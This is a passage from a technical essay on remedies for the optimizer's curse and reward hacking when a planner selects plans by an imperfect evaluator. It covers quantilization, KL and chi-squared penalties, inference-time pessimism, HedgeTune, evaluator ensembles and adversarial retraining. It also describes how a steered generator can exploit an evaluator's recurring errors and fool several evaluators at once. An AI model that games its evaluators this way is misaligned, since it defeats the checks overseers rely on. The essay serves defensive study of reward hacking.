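In both cases the scorer was outside the agent. An agent that studies a scorer to pass its test is acting as an evaluator modeller, but this does not show that the agent's own ranking step chose a plan that fooled its own evaluator. If the agent expects the scorer to accept a cheat, and it does, the agent has judged its plan correctly and only the outside scorer is wrong. To find out whether the agent also fools itself, researchers would need to get its estimate of each plan before it acts, then compare those estimates with the results, measured against both the agent's goal and the designer's.

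## Choosing a remedy that fits the kind of error

Suppose a flaw makes the evaluator give a worthless plan a score of 100, while the best plan that doesn't benefit from the flaw scores 8. If the designer blames random noise and shrinks every score halfway towards zero, the worthless plan gets 50 and the better one gets 4. The forecast has improved, but the planner still picks the worthless plan.

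Averaging repeated scores can make this worse. Suppose the worthless plan's 100 points come from a mistake that recurs at every scoring, and each score also has random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging 100 scores per plan reduces the noise to 1 but leaves the mistake unchanged. If true values have a standard deviation of 10 around zero, the lower noise leads the designer to raise the shrinkage factor k from 0.5 to 0.99, which brings the worthless plan's corrected score from 50 back up to 99.

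Treating ordinary noise as an attack is also a mistake. In the standard normal example, cutting the search from 1,000 plans to ten lowers the chosen plan's average error, but it lowers the plan's average true value by just as much.

### Limiting how far selection can go

If true value falls as a blind search widens, the simplest remedy is to compare fewer plans. If each draw from the generator produces plan x with probability P(x), a planner that compares n draws chooses x with probability at most n × P(x), because it can only choose a plan that was drawn. A plan that fools the evaluator but turns up once in a million draws can therefore win at most one in 10,000 comparisons of 100 plans, however high it scores.

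Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another limit called quantilization, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it with the example of an AI system that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer works as follows:

1. Draw many plans from a generator whose ordinary plans are acceptable.
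2. Score them and keep the top fraction q.
3. Carry out one of these at random.

A plan in the top fraction then has probability P(x)/q, and every other plan has probability zero. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as common as before. If plans can do harm but never negative harm, it follows that

average harm of the quantilizer's plans ≤ (1/q) × average harm of the generator's plans.

The designer does not need to know which plans are harmful. Drawing more plans in the first step locates the cutoff more precisely but does not strengthen the selection.

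In Wahi's five-output example, the best-of-n average peaked at 0.68. A quantilizer that keeps the top 20 per cent (q = 20 per cent) averages 0.79, because most of what it keeps is output c, which is worth 0.90. At q = 1 per cent, it keeps only the two overrated outputs and averages 0.25, which is worse than picking an output at random. The designer therefore has to choose q as carefully as n.

The guarantee also depends on the generator. If the generator's ordinary plans cause an average harm of 0.1, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause an average harm of 10. If something has steered the generator so that 1 per cent of its proposals fool the evaluator, those proposals can fill the entire top 1 per cent. The cap also applies to good plans, so the quantilizer will almost never choose an excellent plan that the generator proposes once in a trillion draws.

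### Whether a milder search is good enough

In an online debate about AI alignment, one researcher objected that mild optimization reduces the optimizer's curse without removing it, because any preference for high scores still favours plans that the evaluator overrates. He expected the remaining bias to build up over repeated choices unless something bounded it, and he doubted that a planner could be mild enough to be safe and still do better than picking at random.

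Another participant replied that he cared about how good the chosen plan was, not whether it was as good as predicted. If the goal is a good result rather than the best conceivable one, an overrated plan can still achieve it.

The standard normal example supports him. If the designer needs a plan worth at least 1, a random plan meets this target 16 per cent of the time, and a random plan from the top 1 per cent of scores meets it about 88 per cent of the time. The best-scored of 1,000 plans meets it about 96 per cent of the time, even though the evaluator overrates that plan by 2.29 on average.

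This reply is weaker if some plans are disastrous, because a good average does not make up for a disaster. In that case, the cap on probabilities provides the finite limit that the critic asked for. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a disastrous plan in each decision. Over 1,000 decisions, the risk could still reach about 10 per cent, so whether the limit is low enough depends on how often the designer uses the planner.

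### Penalizing distance from ordinary plans

Instead of setting a fixed cap, the designer can penalize the planner for moving away from the generator's usual output, typically by β times the KL divergence. The planner's optimal distribution is then the adjusted one derived earlier, now proportional to P(x) × e^(S(x)/β), so a larger β keeps the planner closer to P.

This penalty is weak against heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier power-law example, the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. If those errors are independent of true values, a generator could behave normally 99.9 per cent of the time and otherwise produce only plans with errors above a million. Its average score would rise by about 1,500, its average true value would stay the same, and its KL divergence would be only about 0.03. Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty does not prevent this kind of failure.

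KL is so lenient here because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more common a plan has become. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself:

χ² = ½ × (C − 1), where C is the average of π(x)/P(x) over the plans that the planner chooses.

Here π(x) is the probability that the planner ends up with plan x. In the power-law example, the chi-squared divergence is about 500 billion, so even a small β would rule this strategy out.

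Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, built a selection method on this penalty. They assume that the planner can only draw plans from a fixed generator and look at their scores and probabilities. The quality of the evaluator is ε, the root mean square of its errors on the generator's ordinary plans. A standard inequality then limits the error on the plans that the planner chooses:

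average size of the error ≤ √C × ε.

C is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, for best-of-n and 1/q for a quantilizer. The limit is a worst case. In the standard normal example with 1,000 candidates, the limit is 22, while the actual average error is 2.29.

Huang and colleagues measure how far a planner falls short of an ideal one that makes good plans more common, with C now describing the ideal planner. They prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below ¼ × √C × ε on every problem. For best-of-n, if true values lie between 0 and R, the shortfall is at most roughly

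RC/n + √n × ε,

leaving out constants and logarithms. As in the similar bound mentioned earlier, the first term covers the loss from having too few good candidates and the second covers reward hacking. For example, with R = 1, C = 8 and ε = 0.001, the two terms balance at about 400 candidates, where each is 0.02. The theoretical limit is of the order of √8 × 0.001, or about 0.003. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the second term really does grow in this way, and they prove that on some problems no choice of n closes the gap.

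Their own method, inference-time pessimism, gives each plan the probability

π(x) = P(x) × max(0, (S(x) − λ)/β),

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Plans that score below λ are out. Above λ, a plan's weight grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. The planner first estimates λ from a sample of scored plans. It then goes through candidates one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and carries out the first one it accepts.

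Suppose nearly all plans score 0, one in a trillion scores 1, and β is 0.02. The KL penalty multiplies the rare plan's weight by e⁵⁰, so the planner picks it almost every time. The chi-squared penalty makes that plan only 51 times as common, so the planner still almost never picks it.

With the right β, this method matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. For any fixed β, drawing more candidates can lower performance, but never below a guaranteed level. The right β depends on C and ε, which the designer may not know, and the method needs more candidates than best-of-n (about 2,800 instead of 400 in the example above).

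Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on maths and science questions with four reward models and 20,000 sampled answers per question. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, using the smallest reward model to pick the best of 8,192 answers (best-of-n) lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent compared with an unselected answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n did slightly better than the pessimistic method, raising accuracy by 13.1 per cent compared with 12.4 per cent.

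For one generator, the pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured it, because Huang and colleagues used the best β they found but did not tune n. The results suggest that the method is safer when nobody has worked out how far to search, but they do not show that it beats a well-chosen n. The answers in these tests were either right or wrong, and the theory predicts that in such cases a well-chosen n does nearly as well as any method could.

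### Finding the stopping point from a sample

If the designer can measure the true values of some plans, they can use those measurements to decide how strongly to select. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point beyond which stronger selection lowers true value. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates this threshold from a sample of plans with known scores and true values.

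For best-of-n, HedgeTune uses the same quantities as the search-size curve. With u as a plan's position in the ranking and Q(u) as the average true value at that position, it looks for the n at which

∫ Q(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the chosen plan's average value changes as n grows. The factor 1 + n ln u is positive only near the top of the ranking. At n = 64, plans in roughly the top 1.5 per cent become more likely to be chosen as n grows, and all the others become less likely. The search should stop when the gain from choosing the top plans more often no longer exceeds the loss from choosing the others less often.

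Khalaf and colleagues apply the same idea to two softer ways of choosing. Soft best-of-n draws n plans, multiplies their scores by λ, and picks one by softmax. The designer now sets λ, and should raise it until score and true value are no longer correlated among the plans the method would pick. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of plans and keeps the highest-scoring one. It comes very close to the ideal KL-penalized choice with only one setting to tune.

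Both methods first convert scores to ranks. This gives some protection against heavy tails, because a plan that scores a million then counts no more than any other first-place plan.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the evaluator exactly right except on the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true value. From around 50 candidates, a well-tuned soft choice gained about 10 per cent in true value over ordinary best-of-n, even when the error affected only the top 5 per cent of answers.

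They also used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true value, trained small reward models on preferences it generated, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In cases where best-of-n eventually made the answers worse, the tuned methods stopped near the peak. The best setting was to ignore the small model's scores when it disagreed with the larger one throughout.

The curve can have both a peak and a trough, although Khalaf and colleagues also claim that it can have at most one of them whenever the true values are bounded. Suppose that plans between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the ranking and those in the top 0.1 per cent are worth 1, and all others are worth 0. The chosen plan's average value rises to 0.61 at three candidates, falls to 0.05 at about 45, and climbs to 0.99 by 5,000. An algorithm that looks for a point where the curve is flat could return the trough.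 The designer should therefore plot the whole curve, and replot it whenever the generator or evaluator changes.

### Lower scores for doubtful plans

Pessimism can also go into the score itself. If the evaluator estimates its own uncertainty, the planner can rank plans by

score − c × (standard deviation of the error),

where c sets how cautious it is. In Arbital's example of five reliable good actions and five unreliable bad ones, the planner picks a bad action about 90 per cent of the time when c is 0, about 40 per cent when c is 1, and about 0.3 per cent when c is 3. Shrinkage did as well in this example, but it needed a prior. Pessimism needs only the noise levels, at the cost of rejecting some good plans that are hard to evaluate.

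An ensemble of evaluators can supply the estimate of uncertainty. Suppose three evaluators give a fooling plan scores of 100, 3 and 4, and an honest plan scores of 9, 8 and 10. The fooling plan has the higher average, but a planner that compares each plan's lowest score will choose the honest one. This protection disappears if all three evaluators learned the same mistake and score the fooling plan at about 100.

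In work on language models, Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles help mitigate overoptimization. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues reported that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

A generator with access to an ensemble's combined score can search for plans that fool every evaluator at once. This is harder than fooling one evaluator, but the ensemble's performance on blindly sampled plans does not show how much harder.

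### Making a steered generator less able to exploit the evaluator

If the generator is steered towards the evaluator's errors, the designer can withhold the scores from it. How much this helps depends on what the generator still learns. In the earlier example, the mistake depends on 20 yes-or-no features, each of which raises the score a little. A generator that sees only which of two plans won can still test the features one at a time, so hiding the scores gives almost no protection unless the planner also hides the results of its comparisons.

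A designer can guide the generator with evaluator A and make the final choice with evaluator B, whose results never go back to the generator. But if the designer keeps restarting the generator until B approves a plan, the search still selects for B's errors. Withholding scores also removes partial credit that would help an honest search, and it does nothing against a generator that can work out the evaluator's mistakes another way, as contractor C did.

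The designer can also train the evaluator on the plans it overrated. The generator attacks the evaluator, the designer measures the true value of the winning plans and adds them to the evaluator's training data, and the process repeats. The results so far are mixed. Adversarial retraining made the world models of Agrawal and colleagues much harder to exploit, but after nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo still lost 42 per cent of its games to a new adversary.

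How well repeated repair works probably depends on whether the evaluator's flaws have a common cause. If an evaluator has 1,000 unrelated flaws and each round repairs 50, 550 remain after nine rounds, and exploiting any one of them is enough for the generator to succeed. If all the flaws come from a score that reacts too sharply to tiny changes, smoothing the score could fix most of them at once. Either way, the designer has to test the repaired evaluator against a newly trained generator, because a repair may stop only the old one, as KataGo's first fix did.

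A third option is to rely less on evidence that the generator can manipulate. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a designer who wants to estimate some quality η of an agent, such as how relevant a website is to a search. The designer sees only a measurement x, which the agent can inflate, and uses the estimate βx plus a constant. The agent inflates x in proportion to the weight β and to its own talent for gaming, γ:

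x = η + mβγ,

where m describes how easy the measurement is to manipulate. The more weight the designer gives to x, the less x reveals about η.

If η and γ are independent, each with variance 1, and m = 1, the mean squared error of the estimate is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

| How the designer sets the weight | β | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the measurement | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trusts it as if nobody gamed it | 1 | 1.00 |
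| Refits β to the gamed data until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best β | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Refitting amounts to ordinary shrinkage, with gaming as the noise. Frankel and Kartik prove that the designer should give the measurement even less weight than the data seem to justify. A small cut in β from the refitted value barely worsens the estimate for the data at hand, but it reduces gaming by a larger amount.

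The designer has to commit to the weight β = 0.59. Once agents have responded to it, the weight estimated from the new data is 0.74. If agents expect the designer to switch to 0.74, they will go back to gaming more.

Frankel and Kartik's designer uses the size of the estimate, whereas a planner usually needs only the order of the scores, which would not change if the weight on all evidence were cut by the same proportion. A planner therefore has to cut the weight of manipulable evidence relative to evidence that is harder to fake, for example by giving the forecast of success included in a plan less weight than the result of an independent trial. Their result also assumes that agents differ in their ability to game the estimate and that gaming produces nothing useful.

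### Changing what the generator aims at

All these defences leave the generator with an incentive to look for the evaluator's mistakes. Turner proposes removing that incentive by training a generator to pursue the designer's goal instead of high scores. If this works, the designer has to deal only with accidental errors, which are much easier to handle.

Shah doubted that this is any easier, because the training also depends on accurate evaluation.

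The designer can at least check the outcome by repeating the test on a random sample of unranked proposals, whose average error should now be near zero. But this needs an independent measure of true value, which may be as hard to get as the accurate evaluation Shah had in mind.

The table matches each remedy to the test result that calls for it. More than one row can apply, because a planner may have several kinds of error at once.

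| Test result | Likely diagnosis | Remedy | Sign that the remedy has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner's score drops to its true value when an independent evaluation replaces the first | Optimizer's curse | Shrink each score according to its own noise; re-score the winner for the forecast | Corrected forecasts are still too high on average, especially in wide searches |
| The winner keeps its high score when the same evaluator repeats the scoring, but a different evaluator scores it much lower | A recurring mistake in the first evaluator | Use evaluators built from different data and go by the lowest score | Winners satisfy every evaluator and still disappoint |
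| True value falls as a blind search widens | Large errors among the highest-scoring plans | Limit n, quantilize, or use a chi-squared penalty | The chosen plan is worth no more than a random one, or gets worse with further search |
| The generator's plans are worth less than blindly drawn plans with the same score, and the gap disappears when the generator uses a different evaluator | A generator steered towards the first evaluator's errors | Withhold scores and results, retrain the evaluator on fooling plans, give manipulable evidence less weight, or retrain the generator | The gap returns with a newly trained generator |
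| Random proposals have a low average value but an average error near zero | A weak generator | Improve the generator | Scores rise but true values do not |
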